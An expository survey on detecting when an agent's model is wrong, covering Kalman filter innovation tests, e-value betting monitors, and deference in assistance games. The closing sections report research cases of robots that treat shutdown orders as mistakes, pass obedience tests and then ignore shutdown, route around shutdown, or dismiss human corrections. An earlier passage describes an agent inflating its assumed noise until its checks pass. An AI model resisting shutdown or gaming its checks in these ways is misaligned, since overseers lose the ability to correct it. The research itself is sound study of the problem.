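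A filter can pass the one-step NIS test and fail a whiteness test. Suppose a quantity makes random steps of variance 1 and is measured with noise of variance 1, but the filter assumes variances of 0.16 for the steps and 3.11 for the measurement noise. The two mistakes offset each other, so the innovations have a variance of 3.89, as the filter expects, and the NIS exceeds its limits no more often than it should. But the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.79 when its actual error is 1.37. Successive innovations have a correlation of 0.54, which a whiteness test on 100 innovations would easily detect.

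In *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, Mehra (1970) introduced a correlation test of whether a filter is working optimally and a method for estimating the noise covariances Q and R when it is not. In *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, Alspach (1972) found that Mehra's test of whether this estimation was complete needed modifying.

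Errors can also be correlated between sensors at the same moment. Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, drew pairs of innovations that had the right variances but a correlation of 0.5. A test on each innovation and a test on the sum of squares over 100 samples both caught fewer than 2% of these cases. A test on the whole sample covariance matrix caught 99%. They also simulated a receiver measuring its distance from two satellites, where the atmosphere caused similar errors in both signals. The covariance test flagged every run within 26 seconds, while the sum-of-squares test flagged about 6% of runs at any given time.

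Even a complete set of tests may not show which assumption to change. Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, point out that different combinations of dynamics and noise can give identical measurement statistics. They prove that in a standard tracking model, if the sensor measures only position and nothing restricts the form of the process noise, no amount of data can determine that noise, even when the dynamics are known.

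### Discarding surprising measurements first

Many tracking systems reject a measurement before the update if its NIS is too large. This validation gate is meant to keep out false readings, such as a radar echo from another object. But if the system then tests its model using only accepted measurements, it leaves out the strongest evidence against that model.

Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, calculates the size of this effect for a filter whose model is entirely correct. With two-dimensional measurements, the mean NIS should be 2. With a gate that accepts a share p of valid measurements, the mean among those accepted is

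2 × [1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ÷ p]

For the common choice of p = 0.95, this gives a mean of 1.685. If two measurements pass the gate and the system keeps the one closer to its forecast, the mean drops to 0.91. A filter that assumes somewhat too little noise could therefore have an average that looks normal.

In 1,200 simulated tracks of 120 steps each, Or also had the system adjust its assumed measurement noise to bring the accepted NIS back to 2. The assumed noise fell to about 80% of the true value, which made S smaller and the gate tighter, so the filter rejected more valid measurements. Dividing the accepted NIS by its expected shrinkage kept the assumed noise at about 104% of the true value and reduced the tracking error, although the filter still understated its error somewhat.

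A gate can also disable an alarm completely. The 95% gate for two-dimensional measurements is 5.99, and the upper limit of a two-sided 95% test is 7.38, so no accepted measurement can reach that limit. The rejection rate is still informative, because a correct filter with this gate rejects about 5% of valid measurements, and an agent that counted its rejections would notice if the rate rose to 50%. Gating is a simple case in which an agent's own choices shape the data it uses to check its model.

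### What the filter does after an alarm

The usual response is to raise the assumed process noise, which increases the gain and makes the filter follow new measurements again. Jazwinski and Bailie give a rule for doing this automatically. When the filter tracks one number directly, the noise to add is

q = ν² − S₀, or zero if this is negative

where S₀ is the variance the innovation would have without process noise. The filter adds noise only when an innovation is larger than expected. If one bad reading sets q too high, the filter merely makes larger corrections for a while, and later measurements bring the covariance down again. Anderson and Moore list other remedies, such as giving old data exponentially less weight or setting a floor under the gain.

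These remedies are meant for cases where the motion model is wrong, and they can make estimates worse when it isn't. Torroglosa compared two simpler filters with one that used the innovations to adjust its assumed accelerations. For the satellite with the best tracking data, the simpler filters were accurate to about 500 metres in position and the adaptive one to about 3 kilometres. Torroglosa attributes part of the difference to poor angle measurements, which the adaptive filter treated as unexpected acceleration.

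A system can also run several filters with different models and give more weight to those whose innovations are more probable, but this helps only if one of the models is close to the truth. Lee and colleagues use this method to classify drones by their motion. They also trained a neural network to correct the filter's dynamics and process noise from the measurements alone. On recorded flights, a version constrained by the physics of motion gave nearly correct uncertainty estimates, while a version that could change the dynamics and process noise separately became overconfident.

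All of these repairs keep the filter running without alerting anyone that its model failed. Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues accept this for real-time control, where a usable orbit matters most, but not for analysis after the flight. They argue that unexplained innovations are the source of new discoveries in that analysis, and that compensating for them can destroy the information. Similarly, an agent that raises its assumed noise until its tests pass may act more cautiously, but its mentor loses the evidence needed to correct the model.

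### Warning a pilot

An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver can defer to the crew when it detects a fault. It measures its distance from each satellite and solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With four satellites, some solution always fits the measurements exactly, so there is no residual to test. With a fifth, a fault in one satellite will usually make the distances inconsistent, and the receiver can warn the crew to navigate by other means. With a sixth, it can usually identify the faulty satellite and exclude it.

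This redundancy can't reveal errors that mimic a real change of position. If every measured distance is wrong by the amount that a 500-metre displacement would cause, the distances remain consistent with one another and the receiver reports a position 500 metres off. One faulty satellite will rarely produce this pattern, but several simultaneous faults or an attacker broadcasting counterfeit signals might.

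Slow faults are also hard to detect. *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors* (Quartararo and Langel, 2022) gives satellite clock anomalies and wrong orbit data as examples. A test that uses only current measurements tends to miss an error that is small at any one moment. A Kalman filter that combines satellite and inertial sensor data also absorbs part of each error, so its forecast drifts with the fault.

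Adding up the NIS from the start of the flight catches some slow faults but creates two new problems:

- **Sensitivity to the assumed noise.** Quartararo and Langel consider a test designed for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the filter's assumed covariance is 4% too small, the accumulated test eventually has a rate about a hundred times higher. If it is 4% too large, the rate is about a thousand times lower, and the test also misses more real faults.
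- **Loss of power over time.** In their example, the test would reliably detect a certain fault that began at step 50, but not the same fault at step 200, because by then the sum contains too much ordinary noise.

One solution is to run tests over several recent windows of different lengths and divide the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the tests. In simulations with good inertial sensors, these tests reliably detected faults when the position error had reached only tens of metres.

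Aviation rules also set how quickly a warning must come. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for satellite navigation allow five minutes in oceanic flight, 15 seconds in the area around an airport, 10 seconds on a non-precision approach, which has no vertical guidance, and 6 seconds on a Category I precision approach. The time is counted from when the position error passes a limit. This limit also depends on the phase of flight and is 556 metres on a non-precision approach, for example, so an inconsistency that is harmless over the ocean can require a warning near the runway.

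Receivers also warn the crew when a dangerous error could pass undetected because too few satellites are in view or they are badly placed in the sky. They report that integrity monitoring is unavailable, even though they have found no fault. An agent could similarly defer whenever its checks could not detect an error large enough to matter.

The permitted false-alarm rate in these tests applies to each check, and a filter may run a check every second. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even a filter with a perfect model would exceed its limit about three times in an eight-hour flight.

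## Tests that can run throughout deployment: e-values

An agent that hands control to its mentor whenever its model fails a test may run that test thousands of times, and each false alarm takes up the mentor's time. The agent therefore needs a limit on the chance that a correct model will ever set off an alarm.

Ordinary p-values do not provide a test that can run throughout deployment. Suppose an agent's model is right. After each observation, the agent computes a p-value from all its data so far and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It approaches 100% as the checks continue, because by the law of the iterated logarithm a standardised average of pure noise eventually exceeds any fixed limit. False alarms come even sooner if each check uses fresh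 data. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that anyone who tests a model's calibration daily at the 0.05 level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

Tightening the threshold over time helps only if the threshold shrinks fast enough. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) tried a rule that raises an alarm at check t if the p-value is at most 0.05 ÷ t. The rule gave false alarms in 8.5% of simulated runs, because the sum of these thresholds grows without limit. Dividing by t(t + 1) instead keeps the sum at 0.05, but an alarm at the thousandth check would require a p-value below about one in 20 million.

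### Betting against the model

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis, here the agent's model, is true. If the model is right, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20, since a higher probability would push the expected value above one. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the model.

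One way to produce e-values is to imagine a bettor who stakes money against the model's predictions. The bettor starts with one unit and, before each observation, divides all of it among the possible outcomes. The model sets the odds, so that money on an outcome x with model probability p(x) pays out 1 ÷ p(x) times the stake. If the bettor put a share q(x) on the outcome that occurs, the total changes by a factor of q(x) ÷ p(x). When the model is right, the expected factor is

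Σ p(x) × [q(x) ÷ p(x)] = Σ q(x) = 1

If the model is correct, the bettor cannot make a profit on average, however they divide the money. The shares q are in effect an alternative forecast, and the bettor's wealth E_t after t observations is the likelihood ratio of that forecast to the model.

This wealth is a test martingale, a nonnegative process that starts at one and whose expected next value always equals its present value if the null is true. An e-process is more general. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null is at most one whenever one chooses to stop and look, provided that the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. For every e-process, an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 for martingales gives

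P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

if the null is true. An agent that defers when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever deferring because of a false alarm, however long it runs. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated 10,000 runs of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin, with a bettor who expected 65% heads. The bettor reached 20 in 4.2% of them.

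### A bettor and the alternating bits

Suppose the model in the alternating-bits example is a fair coin, and a bettor suspects that the bits switch too often. The bettor skips the first bit, then gives each switch a probability of 0.9, while the model gives it 0.5, so each switch multiplies the bettor's money by 1.8 and each repeat multiplies it by 0.2. On the alternating stream, the bettor has 18.9 units after five switches and 34.0 after six, so the alarm comes at the seventh bit. If the bits really came from a fair coin, the bettor would typically lose about 40% of the remaining money at each toss.

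The coin agent, however, does not know the bias, so a test of its model must not raise false alarms for any bias. One solution is to divide the bettor's likelihood by that of the best-fitting coin:

E_t = q(x_1, …, x_t) ÷ max over θ of P_θ(x_1, …, x_t)

The best-fitting coin gives the data at least as high a probability as the true coin does, so E_t is never larger than the wealth of someone betting against the true coin. That wealth has an expected value of one at any stopping time, so the threshold of 20 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, whatever the true bias is.

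The extra protection lowers E_t only slightly here, from 34.0 to 31.7 after seven bits, when the best-fitting coin has a bias of 3/7. The alarm still comes at the sixth switch.

This E_t is an e-process but not a martingale. After the first bit it is 0.5, because a coin that always lands on that side fits perfectly. After the second, it is 1.8 if the bits differ and 0.05 if they match. Under a fair coin these average 0.925, so its expected value has risen. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) showed that this freedom to rise is essential for testing whether the order of the bits carries information. Their null, that it carries none, holds for every coin and every mixture of coins. They proved that if a process's expected next value is at most its present value throughout this null, the process can never grow, so a test built on it has no power. They used e-processes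 instead. Because no test can detect every departure from the null, they bet on patterns in which each bit depends on the previous one.

The likelihood of the best-fitting coin is safe to use only in the denominator of the ratio. Polson and colleagues also tested whether a coin was fair with that likelihood in the numerator, which amounts to letting the bettor choose the bets after seeing the results. The ratio reached 20 in 22.5% of runs with a fair coin.

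An agent could also have the bettor play against the agent's own running forecasts, which start from the uniform prior. On the alternating stream, the bettor would have 41 units after only five switches. But the null would include both the coin model and the prior, so the limit on false alarms would hold on average over that prior, not for each possible bias.

### How long an alarm takes

If the bettor's forecast q is exactly right, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(q‖p) per observation. The expected delay before an alarm is then about

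log(1/α) ÷ D(q‖p)

Polson and colleagues checked this approximation with 200,000 simulated runs in which the model was a fair coin and the bettor correctly expected 65% heads. In this setup, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.046 per toss.

| Wealth needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms | Delay from the formula | Average delay in simulation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
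| 10 | 10% | 50.4 | 53.0 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 5% | 65.6 | 68.2 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 100.8 | 103.5 | 65.8 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 115.9 | 118.2 | 69.8 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% adds only 50 tosses to the average delay. But the delay varies widely, and the agent acts on a wrong model until the alarm. Small errors take much longer to detect. If the true chance of heads is 0.55, even a bettor who knows this needs about 600 tosses on average to reach the threshold of 20.

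### Bettors who expect the wrong error

Most bettors will not know the true probabilities. Polson and colleagues simulated a coin with a 55% chance of heads, a model that assumed 50% and a bettor who assumed 80%. Because the model was much closer to the truth than the bettor, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth fell by an average of about 0.154 per toss, and in 500 runs of 300 tosses the bettor never reached the threshold.

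By the same logic as Berk's theorem, the bettor's wealth grows only if the rival forecast is closer to the truth than the model. For this coin, any bettor who assumes more than about 60% heads loses money in the long run.

Polson and colleagues suggest that stalled evidence would alert a practitioner to reconsider the alternative hypothesis. But a bettor also loses money when the model is right, so an agent that checks only whether the evidence has reached the threshold cannot tell whether the model is good or the bettor is betting badly.

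Their main remedy is a mixture, which splits the initial money among bettors with different theories and adds up their holdings. The total is still an e-process, because an average of fair bets is fair. Choosing the richest bettor afterwards does not give an e-process, because if one person bets everything on heads and another everything on tails, one of them always doubles their money on the first toss.

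Suppose nine bettors each start with 1/9 of a unit. The first gives a switch a probability of 0.1, the second 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. On the alternating stream, they together have 19.3 units after eight switches and 32.7 after nine. The alarm comes three switches later than with the 0.9 bettor alone, but the group could also detect a stream that switches too rarely. It would still miss the stream that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, because none of the nine looks two bits back.

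Kazlauskaite used a mixture of 156 bettors to test models of physical systems, such as diffusion and ice flow. A common check accepts a fitted model if its errors are about as large as the measurement noise, but the errors may still form a pattern. Each bettor bet on one pattern, such as a wave or a slope across the region, at one size. Each started with 1/156 of the money, so if only one is right, it must multiply its share by 3,120 for the group to reach 20 times its starting total. This adds only a modest delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of 3,120.

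In a diffusion problem with 501 measurements, the fitted model could not represent the true material. The ordinary check, which allowed errors of up to 1.5 times the noise, accepted the model in all 200 runs, although one of its predictions near the boundary was 15.3% off. The bettors raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 44.5 measurements. When the model was correct, they raised a false alarm in 1 of 200 runs.

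In a simulated ice stream, the fitted model matched the surface speed to within a median of 1.4% but overestimated the flow of ice at the end of the stream by 36%. The betting tests detected the problem after a median of 37 of 200 measurements. Here a repeated test of the size of the errors was slightly faster, with a median of 31.5, because the errors were larger than the noise.

How the money is distributed among the bettors also suggests what the model lacks. Kazlauskaite used this distribution to correct the diffusion models after the fact. Using the ten most successful patterns reduced the prediction error near the boundary from 12–20% to about 4%, but using only three increased it from 12.0% to 16.9% in one of the three test cases. A mentor could therefore use the winning bets as clues, but would need new data to test any correction based on them.

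### What the guarantee requires

An agent's actions partly determine what it observes, which invalidates tests that assume random sampling. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, explains why a bettor's wealth remains valid. The null concerns only the outcome. It states that, given the past and the current input, the outcome follows the model's forecast for that input. For every input, the expected factor is

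Σ p(y | input) × [q(y | input) ÷ p(y | input)] = 1

so it does not matter how the agent chose the input. A robot may try only the doors it expects to open, and the bettor still cannot profit on average if the robot's forecasts for those doors are right.

For this to hold, the agent must fix its forecast and the bettor must place the bet before the outcome is known. The agent must then observe the outcome, or miss it only for reasons unrelated to the result. Suppose the coin is fair but the records omit every flip that repeats the previous one. The bettor who expects switches then multiplies their money by 1.8 on every recorded bet and soon rejects a correct model. Validation gates in tracking filters cause the opposite error, failing to reject a wrong model, because they discard the surprising measurements on which a bettor could have won.

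Deference can also bias the records. If a mentor who knows more than the agent steps in whenever an action is about to go wrong, the agent mostly sees actions that went well. Its forecasts may then look too pessimistic even if they were right given what the agent knew. Recording what happened after each intervention would not fully solve this, because it would not show what the agent's own action would have caused.

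The forecasts also must not be fitted to the outcomes used to test them. Kazlauskaite's guarantee applies to a model fitted before monitoring begins, although refitting it to the noisy test data changed the results very little in most of the experiments. The assumed noise level had a much larger effect. When the rest of the model was correct, the bettors raised an alarm in 23.5% of runs if the assumed noise was 80% of the true level, and in 94.5% if it was half the true level. Assuming twice the true noise produced no false alarms but increased the median delay from 49 measurements to 247.5. The noise level is part of the model, so the alarms point to a real error, but a mentor could respond to them by looking for a missing pattern that does not exist.

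Choi adds that an alarm shows only that the rival forecast did better than the model. For example, a bettor who expects outcomes to be more scattered than the model predicts may also win because the average outcome has shifted. The test also provides no evidence about actions the agent never takes.

### Monitoring calibration

A bettor can test calibration without a rival theory of the world by betting that the values of the probability integral transform will not be evenly spread between 0 and 1.

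Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland in this way. After a short warm-up, the bettor fitted a beta distribution to the earlier values and used it to bet on the next one. For one model's one-month forecasts in the euro area, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole sample gave a p-value of 0.815, which is no sign of a problem. The bettor's wealth stayed near one for most of the sample, but it began to climb in late 2022, after the surge in inflation, and eventually reached about 10 million because the forecasts had become too narrow.

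The same model's forecasts for the United States show how a bettor can adapt too slowly when a model's errors change. In the 1990s the forecasts were too wide, and the bettor's wealth rose to about 10,000. In the early 2000s they became too narrow, but the bettor was still betting on the earlier error and lost much of that wealth. Grob and colleagues point out that this loss did not mean the forecasts had improved. On the full sample, the two errors largely cancelled out and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.97. An agent that deferred once wealth reached 100 would have deferred in the 1990s, but one that looked only at the latest value might later have concluded that its model had recovered.

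Slow feedback weakens the test. When forecasts are made 12 months ahead, the next 11 are due before the result of the first is known. Grob and colleagues therefore divide the data into 12 interleaved series, bet on each separately and average the highest wealth each has reached. To keep the limit on false alarms at 1%, this average has to reach about 675 instead of 100. An agent that learns the results of its actions only much later would face the same problem.

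Farran's PITMonitor is designed to detect changes in calibration. It ranks each new value of the transform among the earlier ones and uses a histogram of past ranks to bet that some ranks will be more common than others. Since the time of the change is unknown, it reserves a share 1 ÷ [t(t + 1)] of the initial money for a bettor who starts at time t. These shares add up to one, so Ville's inequality still applies.

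Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, it gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small region and spread. An existing method called ADWIN was faster, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115, and gave false alarms in 0.9% of streams. However, its guarantee covers each window of data and not the whole stream, so its false-alarm rate could rise over a longer run.

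PITMonitor raises no alarm about a model that is wrong in the same way from the start, because its null hypothesis is that calibration stays the same, whether good or bad. It would also miss the alternating bits, as would the inflation test, because both bet only on how often each value occurs.

### Testing part of a model

A mentor can respond better to an alarm that shows which part of a model has failed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict whether homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, and separates errors in the overall number of early repayments from errors in ranking the borrowers. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model may predict too few early repayments while still ranking the borrowers correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and bets only on which loans are repaid, so it needs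 no estimate of the overall level. A separate test monitors that level.

Xu applied both tests to American mortgage data from January 2016 to August 2025. The level test raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test of the link between scores and repayments, which looked for a weakening beyond a set tolerance, raised no alarm for either model. Xu recommends adjusting the predicted level after an alarm from the level test, and reviewing the model if the link has weakened.

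Another of Xu's tests starts afresh every month and looks for any change in that link. It raised an alarm for the unchanged model in April 2018. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits false alarms to an average of no more than one every 20 months, but does not limit the chance that one will ever occur. In simulations with a constant link over 144 months, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 7% of runs, far fewer than the guarantee allows.

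## Robots that obey when no hypothesis explains the human

A statistical test can show that an agent's model has failed, but the agent still needs a rule for what to do next. Roboticists have worked on such rules for robots that infer what a person wants from the person's orders or movements. The robot's hypothesis class is a set of possible objectives, and it is misspecified if the person cares about something none of them includes.

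### When waiting pays

Much of this work uses assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward but only the person knows what it is. In the off-switch game, a simple example, the robot is considering an action of unknown value U, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a fully rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot could expect from acting at once or switching itself off.

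When people make mistakes, a robot can do worse by waiting for a person's decision than by acting at once. Suppose the action will gain or lose one unit, the robot gives the gain a probability p above one half, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 on average, and waiting is worth p − e. Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. A robot that is 60% sure of a gain should wait for a person who errs 30% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should not wait even for a person who errs 2% of the time.

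*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty waits so often that it is of little use. A misspecified robot is more likely to be too certain. Its posterior can put 99% probability on a false objective, and the robot then stops waiting for the person when their judgement would help most.

### Obedience and its price

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or another. An action a has a list of features φ(a), such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle. Its reward is θ·φ(a), where θ holds the weight the person puts on each feature. The robot knows the features but not θ. The person is noisily rational and gives the order a with a probability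 proportional to

exp(θ·φ(a) ÷ T)

where T is the noise level. At T near zero the person always orders the best action, and at very high T the orders are random. Most of the analysis assumes that each round is independent of the others.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order. The robot's autonomy advantage is the expected reward of the action it takes minus the reward of the action the person ordered, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

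If the robot's model is right, the best policy is to average θ over the posterior and take the action that scores highest under that average. In expectation, this policy does at least as well as blind obedience, and it is the same as blind obedience only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it ends up following orders only when they are optimal. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from the robot, although it learns from them more slowly.

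The results change when the robot has the wrong list of features. In simulations, a robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the right list, and its advantage over a robot that simply followed orders still rose to the maximum. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could serve the person worse than an always obedient one.

Suppose there are ten actions and the robot knows only one feature, speed. A positive weight makes the fastest action best and a negative weight makes the slowest best, but no weight favours any of the eight in between, so the robot would disobey an order for one of those eight whatever it had learned. Each added feature lets the robot explain more orders. With nine or more unrelated features, each of the ten actions is almost always best under some set of weights.

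### A test over ten orders

Milli and colleagues propose a detection rule for a robot that has no prior and acts on its maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders received so far most probable. After a single order, this is the θ that most strongly favours the ordered action, so the robot follows a first order whenever some θ would make it the best action. The estimate needs a cap on the size of the weights, since larger weights always fit a single order better. If the feature list is adequate, the robot should follow nearly every first order.

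The rule turns this into a test:

1. For the first B rounds, the robot obeys every order. The simulations used ten rounds.
2. For each of these orders, the robot computes the maximum-likelihood estimate as if that order were the first, and records whether it would have followed the order on the basis of that estimate.
3. If the share it would have followed is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it begins to act on its estimate from all the orders.

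In the simulations, this robot earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did as well when none were.

The test works well when the robot's hypothesis class is very poor. A robot that models only speed, working for a person who does not care about speed, could explain only about two orders in ten. With ε below 0.1, a single inexplicable order among the first ten is enough to keep the robot obedient. But if only one order in twenty is inexplicable, there is a 60% chance that the first ten include none, and the robot never repeats the test. A robot that models nine of the person's ten features would nearly always pass, because it can explain almost any single choice among ten actions.

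The rule depends on knowing in advance how often a well-specified robot would follow a first order. The maximum-likelihood robot nearly always does, whatever the person wants. A wrong value of the noise level T doesn't change this, because it only rescales the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The optimal policy also uses a prior, which can outweigh a first order, so even a well-specified robot might disobey. Milli and colleagues found no simple property of the optimal policy that could serve the same purpose. One could simulate the expected rate from the prior, as Hjort and colleagues do for predictive checks, but then the test would rely on the prior being right.

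### Confidence on a robot arm

The ten-order test gives one verdict, early on. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate its confidence from each human input. They model the probability of a movement as proportional to

exp(−β × C_θ(movement))

where C_θ is the movement's cost under objective θ. The parameter β works in the opposite direction to T, since a high β means that the person acts almost optimally and a β of zero means that the person acts at random. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer β and θ together by Bayes' rule.

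If some objective θ explains what the person did, the belief concentrates on that θ with a high β. If none does, the movement looks close to random under all of them, and the belief shifts to low values of β for every θ. The proposed trigger fires when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. This works only if the weights in θ have a fixed overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions.

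The experiments used a robot arm with seven joints that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. Its objectives combined three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand in each of four scenarios.

| Goal of the demonstration | In the robot's class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right objective |
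| Keep the cup away from one's body | No | Low β for every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the right objective |

From the other starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot had a wrong explanation that fitted well. The table scenario had the reverse problem, because the best path under the robot's formula lowers the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so their sensible movements looked like noise.

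Bobu and colleagues also studied physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. A full Bayesian update would be too slow, so they estimate β from the effort of the push:

β̂ = k ÷ [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight people give to their own effort. If a person twists the arm to level the cup and the robot's model includes only height, most of the effort looks wasted, so β̂ is low. In a test with 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

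In the final study, 12 people corrected either the height or the tilt of the cup. One version of the robot learned from every push with a fixed β, and the other used the estimate to decide how much to learn. The version with the estimate ended up significantly closer to the desired movement when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but there was no difference when the robot had it. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimate (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate that version significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

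Those ratings make sense given what the robot did when its confidence was low. It discounted the push and largely kept its previous objective, rather than stopping or asking for help. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification in collaborative work, and dismiss inexplicable corrections when it is carrying out a task close to a person. The same evidence of misspecification can therefore lead a robot either to defer to a person or to dismiss their correction. Discounting an odd push does little harm when the arm is carrying a cup, but a robot that always did this would be impossible to correct on the matters its hypothesis class leaves out.

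The main limitation Bobu and colleagues report is that a rich hypothesis class will usually contain some wrong objective that nearly fits a given input, so the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. They expect that only many varied inputs can expose the error, because no single wrong objective is likely to fit them all. This complicates the advice to give robots more features, since extra features make a robot more obedient but also make it harder to detect that one is still missing. The robot also cannot tell from a low β whether the class of objectives or the model of human noise is wrong.

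### Corrections that look like mistakes

Misspecification is easy to detect when a person does something the robot's model rules out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, say that the robot should then revert to a safe baseline policy. Misspecification is harder to detect when the robot thinks the action possible but misreads it. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper prefers higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst cases they found, the robot's inference shifted strongly towards the opposite of the true objective.

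*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) applied this concern to shutdown orders. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it expects either 2 or 54. When θ is 1, this loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average outcome is about −1.05.

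Adding a shutdown order does not help, where shutting down is worth zero. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but shutting down is worse than continuing under both values, so it treats the order as a mistake. It assumes that people give a random order less than 1% of the time. Such a mistake is equally likely under either value of θ, so by Bayes' rule the order does not change the robot's belief.

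A predictive check would help here, since the robot's own model gives a shutdown order a probability below 1%, and two independent ones a probability below 1 in 10,000. Milli and colleagues' rule would also keep this robot obedient if it received such orders during the burn-in. Carey accepts that their rule can stop a robot from acting on a bad plan, but describes a case in which it fails. In that case, the robot's model records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person orders the good action every time, and the robot predicts each order perfectly. It passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was to shut down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown orders.

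Carey also considers hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives an average outcome of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where no one can shut it down, it takes that route. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down makes the result depend on whether the detour has a tiny drawback or a tiny benefit. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong.

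A robot can also resist correction when its hypothesis class contains the true objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which the robot considers two possible shapes and assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the true shape and one of two sensible moves for the other, so seeing it doubles the odds of the true shape. If the robot began with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, it still favors that shape and completes it whatever the person does. A predictive check would not trigger deference, because the robot expects each of the person's moves.

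Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it, which lets it tell the two shapes apart after one move. But Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found that this assumption can backfire. They used data from 60 people who demonstrated which tiles in a grid were safe, some simply to earn points and others also to teach a learner. A robot that expected teaching inferred the rewards less accurately than one that did not. It was less accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their kind of robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

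Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people's behaviour better but infer their objective less accurately. A robot whose predictions of human behaviour pass every check may therefore still be wrong about what people want.

### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with no errors in its code may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

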